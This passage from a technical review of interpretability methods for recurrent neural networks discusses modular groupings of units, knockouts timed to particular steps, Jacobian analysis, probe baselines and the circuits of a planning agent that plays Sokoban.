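The Jacobian works better along the path, probably because the network's state follows that path during the trial. But even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

In one network trained to compare signals, pairs of units with more similar input weights also tended to have more correlated activity (a correlation of 0.51). Tanner and colleagues then used the input weights to divide the units of 100 such networks into two modules. They held one signal at a high value and removed the strongest positive connections inside one module. Removing connections in module 1 moved the network closer to the boundary between its two decisions when signal 1 was high, but had little effect when signal 2 was high. The reverse was true for module 2.

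These removals, unlike the cuts to the output, show that the modules matter to how the network accumulates evidence. But the result is to be expected if a module consists of the units that signal 1 excites, since weakening their connections to each other should mainly weaken the response to signal 1.

Tanner and colleagues also tested whether units with correlated activity have similar functions. They disabled each unit in turn, started the network from 625 hidden states, and measured how far each next state moved from its usual position. Pairs of units with more strongly correlated activity tended to have more similar effects. This relationship was fairly strong in the go/no-go task (a correlation of 0.59) but weak in the comparison task (0.26), where similarity in activity accounted for about 7% of the variation in how similar the effects were.

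### Wiring and short cycles

In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) asked what a network's wiring lets it compute, without considering its activity. Each unit in their small networks starts at 0 or 1, according to its input bit. The units then update three times, and a readout unit gives a yes-or-no answer. Any unit may connect to any other but not to itself.

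Four units can be wired in 4,096 possible ways. There are 65,536 Boolean functions, each a different way to assign "yes" or "no" to the 16 possible inputs. Talpir and Schneidman trained every wiring on every function, about 268 million combinations, and tried ten random starting points for each.

Most wirings could compute only a few functions exactly, but those with short cycles could compute many more. In a 2-cycle, two units connect to each other, and in a 3-cycle, three units connect in a ring. Wirings with such cycles were often the sparsest ones that could compute a given function. The number of connections alone predicted capacity poorly, but adding the numbers of 2-cycles and 3-cycles made the prediction almost as good as one based on the full wiring diagram.

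Part of this result follows from the design. No unit connects to itself, so each unit's value depends only on the other units one step earlier. An input bit can therefore affect the answer only through a route of exactly three connections. A four-unit network without cycles has at most one such route, a chain through all four units, so its answer can depend on only one of the four bits. Such a network can compute at most four of the 65,536 functions. A cycle keeps the other bits circulating until the readout. Talpir and Schneidman likewise suggest that cycles act as a short-term memory. In networks that allow self-connections, a single unit can hold a bit, so short cycles between units may matter less.

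The advantage also appeared in networks of up to 100 units, ten of which received input. Random wirings did better than equally dense wirings without cycles. To test whether cycles help only by spreading each input more widely, Talpir and Schneidman built networks without 3-cycles in which each input reached as many units as possible within three steps. These did poorly too, often worse than ordinary networks without cycles. Adding 3-cycles to sparse random networks improved their accuracy.

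These scores all describe whole networks, but they also give a reason not to infer a group's function from its wiring. Four fully connected units could learn essentially every Boolean function, with different weights for each, so knowing that four units are densely connected barely narrows down which function they compute.

Strong connections can also join units with different functions. In the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, grouping units by wiring would put unit 1150 with the two number units. That group makes sense as a circuit, but unit 1150 appears to control the storage of grammatical number, while the other two units store it.

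Béna and Goodman tested whether separate wiring produces separate functions. They trained networks made of two recurrent modules and varied how densely the modules connected to each other. The modules reliably specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them. Specialisation also required an environment with separable features, and it emerged more readily when the network had few resources. It also changed over time, so a module's degree of specialisation may differ from one step to the next.

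### Clusters of units that serve the same tasks

A researcher can also train one network on many tasks and group the units by the tasks that engage them. Yang and colleagues did this in 2019, training networks of 256 units on 20 tasks adapted from animal experiments. Some tasks required the network to remember a direction, and others required it to choose the stronger of two signals or respond in the direction opposite the stimulus. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

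Researchers calculated how much each unit's activity varied between stimuli in each task. A unit with activities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a task's three stimuli has a variance of 0.06 in that task, while a unit that stays at 0.8 has a variance of 0. They divided each unit's variances by its largest variance, then used k-means to group units with similar patterns of variance across tasks.

One network had about 15 clusters, which Yang and colleagues silenced one at a time. Silencing each cluster mainly affected certain tasks. Silencing one affected tasks with a reversed response, and silencing two others affected decisions about one of the two input channels. Another cluster's activity varied both in simple decisions and in comparisons of two signals separated by a delay, which suggests that the clusters correspond to processes that several tasks share.

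Task variance can miss a unit that matters to a task but whose activity doesn't vary. For example, a unit might stay active at a constant level throughout a task and keep the rest of the network in the right mode. Its variance in that task would be 0, but silencing it could ruin performance.

For two tasks, a simple ratio shows which one engages a unit more:

$$\frac{V_1 - V_2}{V_1 + V_2}$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the unit's variances in the two tasks. The ratio is 1 if the unit varies only in task 1, −1 if it varies only in task 2, and 0 if it varies equally in both. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies this ratio to 20 networks trained on five tasks. The researchers also silenced shared and specialised clusters in one network and measured how often it completed a trial and how often it was right. The two measures distinguish a network that can no longer respond from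 one that responds wrongly.

*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes two tests of a cluster's role in a task. The researchers disconnected a single cluster to see whether the network needed it, and left only one cluster active to see whether it could do the task alone. They found that a cluster's contribution to the same task could differ considerably between input channels.

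The type of unit affects whether such clusters appear. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of the networks whose units have no upper limit on their output (ReLU and a smooth version of it called softplus) had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks whose units level off, such as tanh units, had only two, the smallest number the clustering method allowed. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference.

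### Dynamical motifs shared between tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, offer an explanation and describe what the clusters do. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and split each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. The input changes from one period to the next, and the network's fixed points change with it. A dynamical motif is a pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that performs one computation and recurs wherever that computation is needed.

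One motif is a ring attractor, a circle of fixed points on which each position stores a direction. During the memory period of one task, the network's state stays on this ring, in a part of the hidden space that the output weights do not project to the output. When the "wait" input turns off, the ring tilts so that the output weights do project it, and the network responds in the stored direction.

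To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one to the other in about 20 steps and searched for fixed points at each step. The two tasks use versions of the same structure if the fixed points move smoothly, and probably don't if the relevant point jumps. Two tasks that require memory of a direction shared a ring, while two that require memory of a category shared a pair of separate attractors, which held the category but not the direction. The same network can therefore have a continuous memory for some tasks and a two-state memory for others.

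For two tasks with little in common, an immediate response towards a stimulus and a delayed response away from it, the fixed points jumped as the input changed from one task's to the other's. Driscoll and colleagues caution that a different route between the two inputs might still connect the fixed points. They also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without noise. These networks shared motifs too, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

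Driscoll and colleagues then repeated the cluster analysis using task periods instead of whole tasks. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In two of these tasks, it distorted the fixed points during the response period, when the motif was in use, but not during the stimulus period. Silencing a cluster for reversed responses barely changed the fixed points for ordinary responses. However, the cut-off between clusters was arbitrary, and Driscoll and colleagues sometimes merged neighbouring clusters before silencing them.

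Their explanation for the tanh networks is that the clusters exist but do not line up with individual units. Computations that might interfere with each other should use perpendicular directions in the hidden space. If two units can each be positive or negative, they can provide the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular even though each involves both units. If activity can't be negative, two directions are perpendicular only when no unit takes part in both, so each computation needs its own units. A penalty on activity during training strengthens the tendency to use separate units.

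Consistent with this account, the tanh networks grouped the task periods much as the other networks did, although their individual units were less specialised. Silencing one unit in the tanh example would damage both computations. A search for groups of units could therefore succeed in one network and fail in another, even if their computations are equally separate.

### Training a network to form separate groups

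The groups described so far emerged without anyone imposing them. Tomoda and colleagues instead divided 40 units into two groups of 20. They trained the network to hold two independent bits, each with its own "on" and "off" pulses, and penalised mutual information between the groups.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for two sets of 20 continuous values, so a second network estimated it. This network learned to tell whether a pair of group states came from the same moment or had been randomly shuffled. The more easily it can do so, the more information the groups share. Training alternated between the two networks, with 20 updates to the second network for each update to the main one.

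With the penalty, each group tended to specialise in one bit. The modularity of the correlations averaged 0.30 over 20 runs, compared with −0.02 without the penalty. All 20 networks solved the task in both conditions, and without the penalty most units responded to both bits, so the task does not require separate groups.

The wiring separated less than the activity. Its modularity averaged 0.11 and was below 0.1 in half of the runs. In one of these runs, one group stored both bits and the other carried mostly noise. This satisfies the penalty, because noise shares little information with anything. Low mutual information between two groups is therefore not evidence that each has a function.

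In the ten runs that developed modular wiring, modularity rose first in the activity, within about 300 training steps, and more slowly in the weights. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in wiring. The order of these changes is consistent with that idea but does not establish it. Because the ten runs were chosen for their final wiring, they cannot be used to estimate how often modular wiring follows modular activity.

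A second experiment trained GRUs to separate two chaotic signals from their sum. An algorithm then grouped the units using the correlations, without being given the preset groups. Its agreement with the preset groups averaged 0.93 (1 is a perfect match) for networks trained with the information penalty and 0.02 for networks trained without it.

Tomoda and colleagues then removed a different penalty, the one on large weights. The activity's modularity stayed at 0.38, but the wiring's fell from 0.09 to 0.01. Groups of units can therefore be active separately with very little separation in the wiring, and a researcher who looked only at these networks' weights would have missed both groups.

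### Where the groupings agree and differ

The groupings agree best when each function has its own inputs, units and outputs. In the successful runs of the two-bit task, the units for one bit were active together, connected mainly to each other, and took their input from that bit's pulses. Grouping the units by activity, wiring or function would then give nearly the same groups.

The groupings differ when units contribute to one function in different ways. For example, two units may help to store a direction, one most active for "left" and the other for "right". Both vary in the same tasks, so grouping by task variance puts them together. Their activity is negatively correlated, so Tanner and colleagues' version of modularity would tend to separate them. Grouping by wiring might separate them too, since Yang and colleagues found that units in one cluster could have quite different incoming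 and outgoing weights because they contributed to the same function in different ways.

Timing can also make groupings by activity and wiring disagree. In the ring described earlier, three units pass a bit from one to the next. If a unit is at 0 when it does not hold the bit, and the bit is equally often +1 and −1, the correlation between any two units is 0. Clustering by activity would then find no group, although the three units form a single memory. The group is easy to see in the wiring because the ring is a 3-cycle.

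Grouping units by activity or by wiring can miss pairs that work together. Suppose one unit holds a random key bit and another holds a bit encrypted with it. Their activities have a correlation of 0, and the units need no connection to each other because the output stage can combine them. An experimenter who knocked out one unit at a time would find that both matter, but would still have to examine the output stage to learn that they work as a pair.

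## Finding circuits by intervening at particular time steps

Most of the knockouts described so far disable a unit for a whole sequence. They can show that the network needs the unit, but not when. In the ring of three units that pass a bit from one to the next, disabling any unit throughout a long trial destroys the bit, so the result is the same for all three. Disabling a unit for a single step destroys the bit only if the unit holds it at that step. Repeating this for every unit and step would trace the bit's path around the ring.

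### Choosing a replacement value

An experimenter disables a unit by replacing its value. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes three standard kinds of knockout, which set the unit to zero, to its mean, or to its value on a different input. The choice of replacement matters especially in a recurrent network, because a change at one step can alter the hidden state at every later step.

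The tanh latch with a recurrent weight of 2 rests at 0.96 (high) or −0.96 (low). Suppose that it is low three quarters of the time, which makes its mean −0.48. An experimenter changes its value once, while it is high, and then lets it run without input:

| Replacement | Value set | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | −0.48 | −0.74 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
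| Value from a run in the low state | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Value from another run in the high state | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Setting the latch to zero is a poor choice here because it never rests at 0 in normal use, and from there even a tiny input would decide which state it enters next. Setting it to the mean switches it to low. If the latch was already low, it would return to −0.96, so this knockout would change the state in only a quarter of trials, even if the network used the latch in all of them.

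Substituting the value from a low run is the clearest test, because the network should then behave as if an input had just reset the latch. The last row is a control, in which nothing should change. Substitution can still produce an artificial hidden state if other units also store the bit, because they keep the old value while the altered unit holds the new one.

The kick neurons in Torre and colleagues' networks are ReLU units, which output exactly 0 whenever they are silent. Zeroing these neurons therefore gave them a value they often have anyway.

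### Damage that the network repairs

A network may also undo a knockout. Suppose two units store the same bit and refresh each other:

$$u_t = v_t = \tanh(u_{t-1} + v_{t-1})$$

Units $u$ and $v$ both start at 0.96. If an experimenter sets $u$ to zero for one step, both units are at 0.74 one step later and back at 0.95 two steps after that. An output read then would show almost no damage. If the experimenter holds $u$ at zero for ten steps, $v$ falls to about 0.35, where noise could more easily erase the bit. Setting both units to zero erases it immediately. The result therefore depends on how long the experimenter disables units and which ones are disabled together.

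A complementary test keeps the suspected units and disables the rest. *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines a circuit as the part of a network that causes a particular behaviour, and calls it faithful if replacing everything outside it with zero, mean or resampled values preserves the behaviour. In the example, briefly knocking out either unit suggests that the network does not need it, but neither unit can hold the bit indefinitely by itself because its own recurrent weight is only 1. Together, the two units pass both the knockout test and this one.

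The network may also recover from damage by computing the missing value again if new inputs still provide the lost information.

### Connections that change from step to step

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, combines knockouts in short time windows with the Jacobian. The knockouts identify the units that matter in each window. The Jacobian, which earlier analyses calculated mostly at fixed points, then shows how these units influence each other at each step.

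For a simple tanh network, the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$ from one step to the next is

$$\frac{\partial h_{i,t+1}}{\partial h_{j,t}} = (1 - h_{i,t+1}^2)\,U_{ij}$$

The weight $U_{ij}$ is fixed after training, but the factor in front of it depends on the receiving unit's value. A weight of 2 has its full effect when the receiving unit is at 0, but an effect of only about 0.17 when that unit is at 0.96 or −0.96, because tanh is nearly flat there. One part of a network can therefore open or close a connection between two other units by moving the receiving unit out of or into this flat region. A researcher can follow a small change over several steps by multiplying the Jacobians of those steps.

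*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) studies models of a simulated zebrafish and averages the Jacobian over 11 states to deal with the flat regions. An averaged map is easy to compare with known wiring, but it doesn't show when each connection is active.

The Jacobian is reliable only for small changes. If an experimenter moves the latch from 0.96 to −0.96, the linear approximation predicts a value of about 0.64 one step later and then a return to the high state, but the latch actually stays low. Knockouts and substitutions can reveal such switches, while the Jacobian shows the routes by which smaller effects spread.

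In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) write that linearising around fixed points is difficult because the researcher must choose the right fixed point and because errors accumulate over time. Linearising at the states the network visits removes the need to choose a fixed point, but errors can still accumulate when the researcher multiplies many Jacobians.

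Testing every unit in every window also takes many runs. With 100 units and ten windows per trial, it requires 1,000 single knockouts, and testing all pairs of units in each window would require 49,500 runs. The method could easily miss units that compensate for each other unless researchers also test groups.

### Memory, switching and gating circuits

The researchers first tested the method on two tasks for which they knew the right answer. One used a ring attractor network, in which a bump of activity among neighbouring units marks a position on a circle. The method recovered the circuits behind bumps that stayed still, travelled around the ring or jumped. The time window matters for a travelling bump because every unit on its route takes part at some point. Knockouts over the whole trial could therefore implicate all of these units, even though only those near the bump hold the position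 at any moment.

The other task was to infer the current state of a hidden Markov model, whereas Torre and colleagues had trained networks to generate such a model's output. Decoding the state from the selected circuits was as accurate as decoding it from the full network, even with noise. This shows only that the selected units hold enough information about the state.

The researchers then studied a latch task in which the right response also depends on a context signal. Their networks obeyed Dale's law, a rule borrowed from neuroscience under which each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. The analysis found separate circuits for three jobs, which correspond roughly to parts of a finite-state machine:

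| Circuit | Corresponding part of the machine | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The current state | Recurrent excitation dominates, and the circuit stays stable when the context changes |
| Switching | A transition | Inhibitory units join in when the state changes |
| Gating | The choice of which transition rule applies | Its connections reconfigure when the context changes |

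The different roles of excitation and inhibition make sense because units that excite each other can keep themselves active, but something else has to shut them down before the network can enter a new state. Averaging over the whole trial would hide that the gating circuit changed while the memory circuit did not. The arrangement resembles one in the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, where a syntax unit appears to control when two other units store grammatical number.

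*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, the version of this work presented at ICML 2026, reports that the method recovered the known circuits in synthetic tasks with high precision and was more robust than choosing units by correlation. High precision means few of the selected units were wrong, but the method could still have missed units that belong to the circuits.

The researchers also applied the method to networks with anatomical constraints, which they trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior data from mice. VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, were involved in processing unexpected stimuli, and some causal contributions were limited to particular times. Further experiments suggested that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's prediction errors, which signal a mismatch between its predictions and what occurred. The researchers intervened only on a model, but the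 results yield a specific prediction for animals. Testing it would require silencing VIP cells in the same time window.

### Steering an agent that plans

The most detailed account of a trained recurrent agent concerns one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error from rewards, without an explicit model of the game's rules.

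The DRC has three LSTM layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one unit for every square of the board. The units in a channel share the same weights, so the design already divides the hidden state into 96 groups, each of which performs the same computation at every square.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this hidden state. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also output "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the current board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activity barely helped, so the information about a square is mostly in that square's own units.

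To test whether the agent used this information, they built 400 levels that each had a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the choice was between routes for the agent, and in the other 200 between routes for a box. They steered the agent towards the long route by adding a probe's vector for "never" to the memory cells on the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had moved. This table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route:

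| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them also diverted the agent. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

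Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that raised a probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha - h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If $p$ is (1, 2), $h$ is (2, 1) and $\alpha$ is 9, the current score is 4 and the new hidden state is (3, 3), which scores 9. When a probe chooses between directions, they also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

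| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Average success in steering | Success with at least one alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. Three of the four probes scored above 70, but only the one for box pushes gave reliable control. Ranking the probes by predictive accuracy alone would have put the "next box" probe second, although it had almost no effect on behaviour.

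Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because the agent often resisted pushes that would get a box stuck. But if each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 87% of the time. The 82.5% is no higher than repeated attempts would produce, so it is not enough by itself to conclude that the failures came from the agent avoiding traps.

When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. They suggest that editing a single square may leave contradictory information elsewhere in the hidden state. The agent also receives the whole board at every step, so it can work out a new plan from the current positions.

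In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on time instead of on units. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although each step reduces its reward. They suspected that this gave the network time to improve its plan. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with waiting periods of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, so in most cases the circle's effect came from the extra computation rather than the movement.

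### Channels that hold the plan

Probes combine many units, and some of those units may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels, which represent future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, while others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

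The two time ranges let the network store two plans for one square. If one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it, a short-term channel holds "right" and a long-term channel holds "down". The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

To test whether path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. They set the old values to zero and let the network recompute the channels from the previous observation and the other channels, which gave more natural values than zero. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the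 larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

Overwriting individual squares in the box channels changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, where a case counted as a success if any alternative direction worked. The earlier probe reached 82.5% by the same measure, a small difference given the uncertainty of both figures. The gain was much larger for the agent's own movements, from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2% with the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the remaining failures by noting that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

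The plan does not depend much on the LSTM's usual memory mechanism. Fixing the forget gates at their mean reduced the solve rate by only 2.7%, and fixing the memory cells at the first of the three runs before each move reduced it by 21%. The same treatment of the hidden state, or of any other gate, left the agent unable to solve any level. Most of the plan therefore passes from step to step through the hidden state and its recurrent weights. The small effect of fixing the forget gates shows only that their variation is unimportant, because a gate fixed at its mean still keeps part of the old value.

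### Weights that change the plan

Because the channels have readable meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the weights between them. These weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies at every square. The main components have different jobs:

| Component | Holds or changes the plan | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | Holds | Store a direction for each square |
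| Kernels that read the board | Changes | Start paths next to boxes, targets and the agent, and erase moves after the agent makes them |
| Extension kernels | Changes | Lengthen a path, forwards from a box or backwards from a target |
| Negative activity at obstacles | Changes | Stops a path and removes its last few squares |
| Inhibition between directions | Changes | Removes the weaker of two competing moves |
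| Next-action channels | Neither | Convert the plan into the next move |

Some extension kernels copy activity from one square to the next in the direction of movement. Others pass activity to a channel for a different direction, which creates a turn. The turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something blocks it. Each kernel moves activity by only one square, but a path can grow by several squares per move because each direction has several channels spread over the layers. Disabling one channel may therefore have little effect.

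When a path hits a wall, the units there become strongly negative. The same extension kernels then carry the negative activity back along the path until another route becomes stronger. In one level, the researchers forced the activity at a wall to be positive, and the agent's plan ran through the wall. In a test on transitions from 512 levels, this change prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions, but they did not check this by filtering out those cases.

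To test this competition, they built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route gained a slight lead and suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is a direct causal test, but in only one level. The same pattern of weights appeared in most of four other networks they trained separately, which suggests the mechanism is not an accident of one training run.

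The account also predicted how to improve the network. On boards much larger than those in training, long paths faded before they reached their targets. If each extension passed on 90% of the activity, for example, only 4% would be left after 30 squares. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

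In another test, the researchers wrote two partly finished routes into the hidden state. Each needed two more squares to reach the target, but one was 13 squares long in total and the other was seven. The agent took the longer route, whose activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the agent took the short one. The network therefore usually finds short paths because they take less time to connect, not because it favors them in general.

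It is less clear whether this process counts as search. Bush and colleagues say it resembles a search that runs forwards from boxes and backwards from targets in parallel. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, partly because they could not find such a value with a probe. The competing routes found in 2025 weaken that conclusion, since the strength of a path's activity helps determine which route survives. However, that strength is not an estimate of total reward and does not account for the penalty for each step.

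### Damage, substitution and mixed mechanisms

Fixing most of the DRC's gates at their means stopped it from solving any level, but this is weak evidence of what the gates do, because many other kinds of damage would have the same effect. When rewriting a square in a path channel produces the predicted push, that is much better evidence of what the channel represents, because few changes would produce that particular action by accident.

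Even a precise intervention can mislead if the network solves the same task in more than one way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that standard procedures return a single circuit for each task without checking whether all examples use it. Suppose a network relies on unit A in half of its trials and on unit B in the other half, and guesses between two answers when the relevant unit is missing. Disabling either unit reduces accuracy from 100% to 75%. An analyst who saw only these averages might conclude that A and B work together in every trial. Comparing individual trials would show that disabling A causes errors in different trials than disabling B.

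Time windows raise a similar problem. If a network makes its decision at step 10 in some trials and step 20 in others, a knockout at step 10 mixes trials that have reached the decision with trials that have not. Aligning the window with an event, such as an input pulse or the push of a box, would target the same stage of the computation across trials.

The units may also be the wrong level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the mechanism of a recurrent computation may be a trajectory through the space of hidden states. In Murray's oscillating network, for example, a knockout could disturb the phase and cause errors even though no single unit stores the phase.

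The Sokoban network is only partly understood. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, moves to a second box and then returns to the first, and their account does not explain what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan it follows, even when the move should not affect the best solution.

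## Checking units and groups against known variables

When a task has known rules, an experimenter can calculate at every step what a machine that solves it would have to store, such as the parity so far or the number of open brackets. There are five ways to check a unit or group against such a variable, in increasing order of strength:

1. The activity of the unit or group correlates with the variable.
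2. A probe reads the variable from the group on new data.
3. The probe does better than a suitable baseline.
4. Disturbing the group harms what the network does with this variable and spares other variables.
5. Writing a different value into the group changes the network's behaviour as the variable predicts.

Checks 1 to 3 concern only what the group carries. Checks 4 and 5 test whether the network uses it.

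### Correlated variables and leaking test data

A unit can correlate with a known variable because it tracks something else that changes at the same time. Suppose a network reads strings of 20 fair random bits, and one unit counts the steps. Over all steps, this unit has a correlation of 0.87 with the number of 1s so far, although it carries no information about which bits the network has read. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing hidden states from the same step of different strings, where the step counter always has the same value. A researcher can also choose inputs that separate the two variables, as Lakretz and colleagues did for the number of open phrases and position in the sentence.

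A probe with hundreds of units as input can fit chance patterns in the training sample, so it needs to be tested on new data. Consecutive hidden vectors are often nearly identical. If a researcher splits time steps randomly between the training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of training vectors, and the probe can score well by memorising them. Keeping all the steps of a string in the same set prevents this. Testing on strings longer than those in training is a stricter check.

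### Baselines for probes

A probe can also succeed by doing the computation itself. If a hidden state stores the last five bits, a flexible enough probe can learn to compute their parity, even if the network never does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

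| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised far more random tags. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

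Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. A linear probe had almost the same accuracy on an untrained LSTM (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey.

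A control task measures only one shortcut, so researchers have to choose one that suits their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was position. The probes predicted whether substituting a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning would succeed, and substitutions succeeded more often with states from early in the chain. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe could solve it only by recognising the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this second control, so they used information besides position. For a parity network, a similar control could give a random label to each combination of the last few bits.

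Shuffling all the labels is a simpler baseline. It shows what a probe scores when no relationship is left to find. A single shuffle can be lucky, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, averages ten. For continuous variables it reports the share of the control error that the probe removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}}$$

If a probe for a count is wrong by 1 on average, and a probe trained on shuffled counts is wrong by 4, the result is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In a recurrent network, shuffling the labels of whole strings is safer than shuffling those of single steps, because labels at neighbouring steps tend to be similar.

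Low selectivity does not prove that a variable is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, and hidden states usually identify the word.

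High selectivity also doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a probe can detect a trace of the latest input bit in the two-unit parity network described earlier, but the network never uses that trace.

### Knockouts that separate functions

Suppose a network reads a string and then answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the number of 1s was odd, whether the string contained an *a*, and whether it began with a *b*. A researcher has a candidate group of units for each question. The following invented figures are the percentages of correct answers after each knockout, where guessing would score 50%:

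| Knockout | Parity | Contains *a* | Begins with *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Group A | 53 | 96 | 97 |
| Group B | 95 | 56 | 98 |
| Group C | 97 | 97 | 51 |
| Random groups of the same size | 92 | 94 | 93 |

Each knockout brings one answer close to chance and barely affects the other two, while random groups do little damage to any of them. This supports separate functions. In a different network, the same experiment might give these results:

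| Knockout | Parity | Contains *a* | Begins with *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Group A | 58 | 61 | 60 |
| Group B | 69 | 73 | 71 |
| Group C | 81 | 84 | 83 |
| Random groups of the same size | 68 | 72 | 70 |

The groups here serve the same functions, though some matter more than others to the network's performance. A researcher who measured only parity accuracy would see it fall from 98% to 58% without group A and might wrongly conclude that the group specializes in parity.

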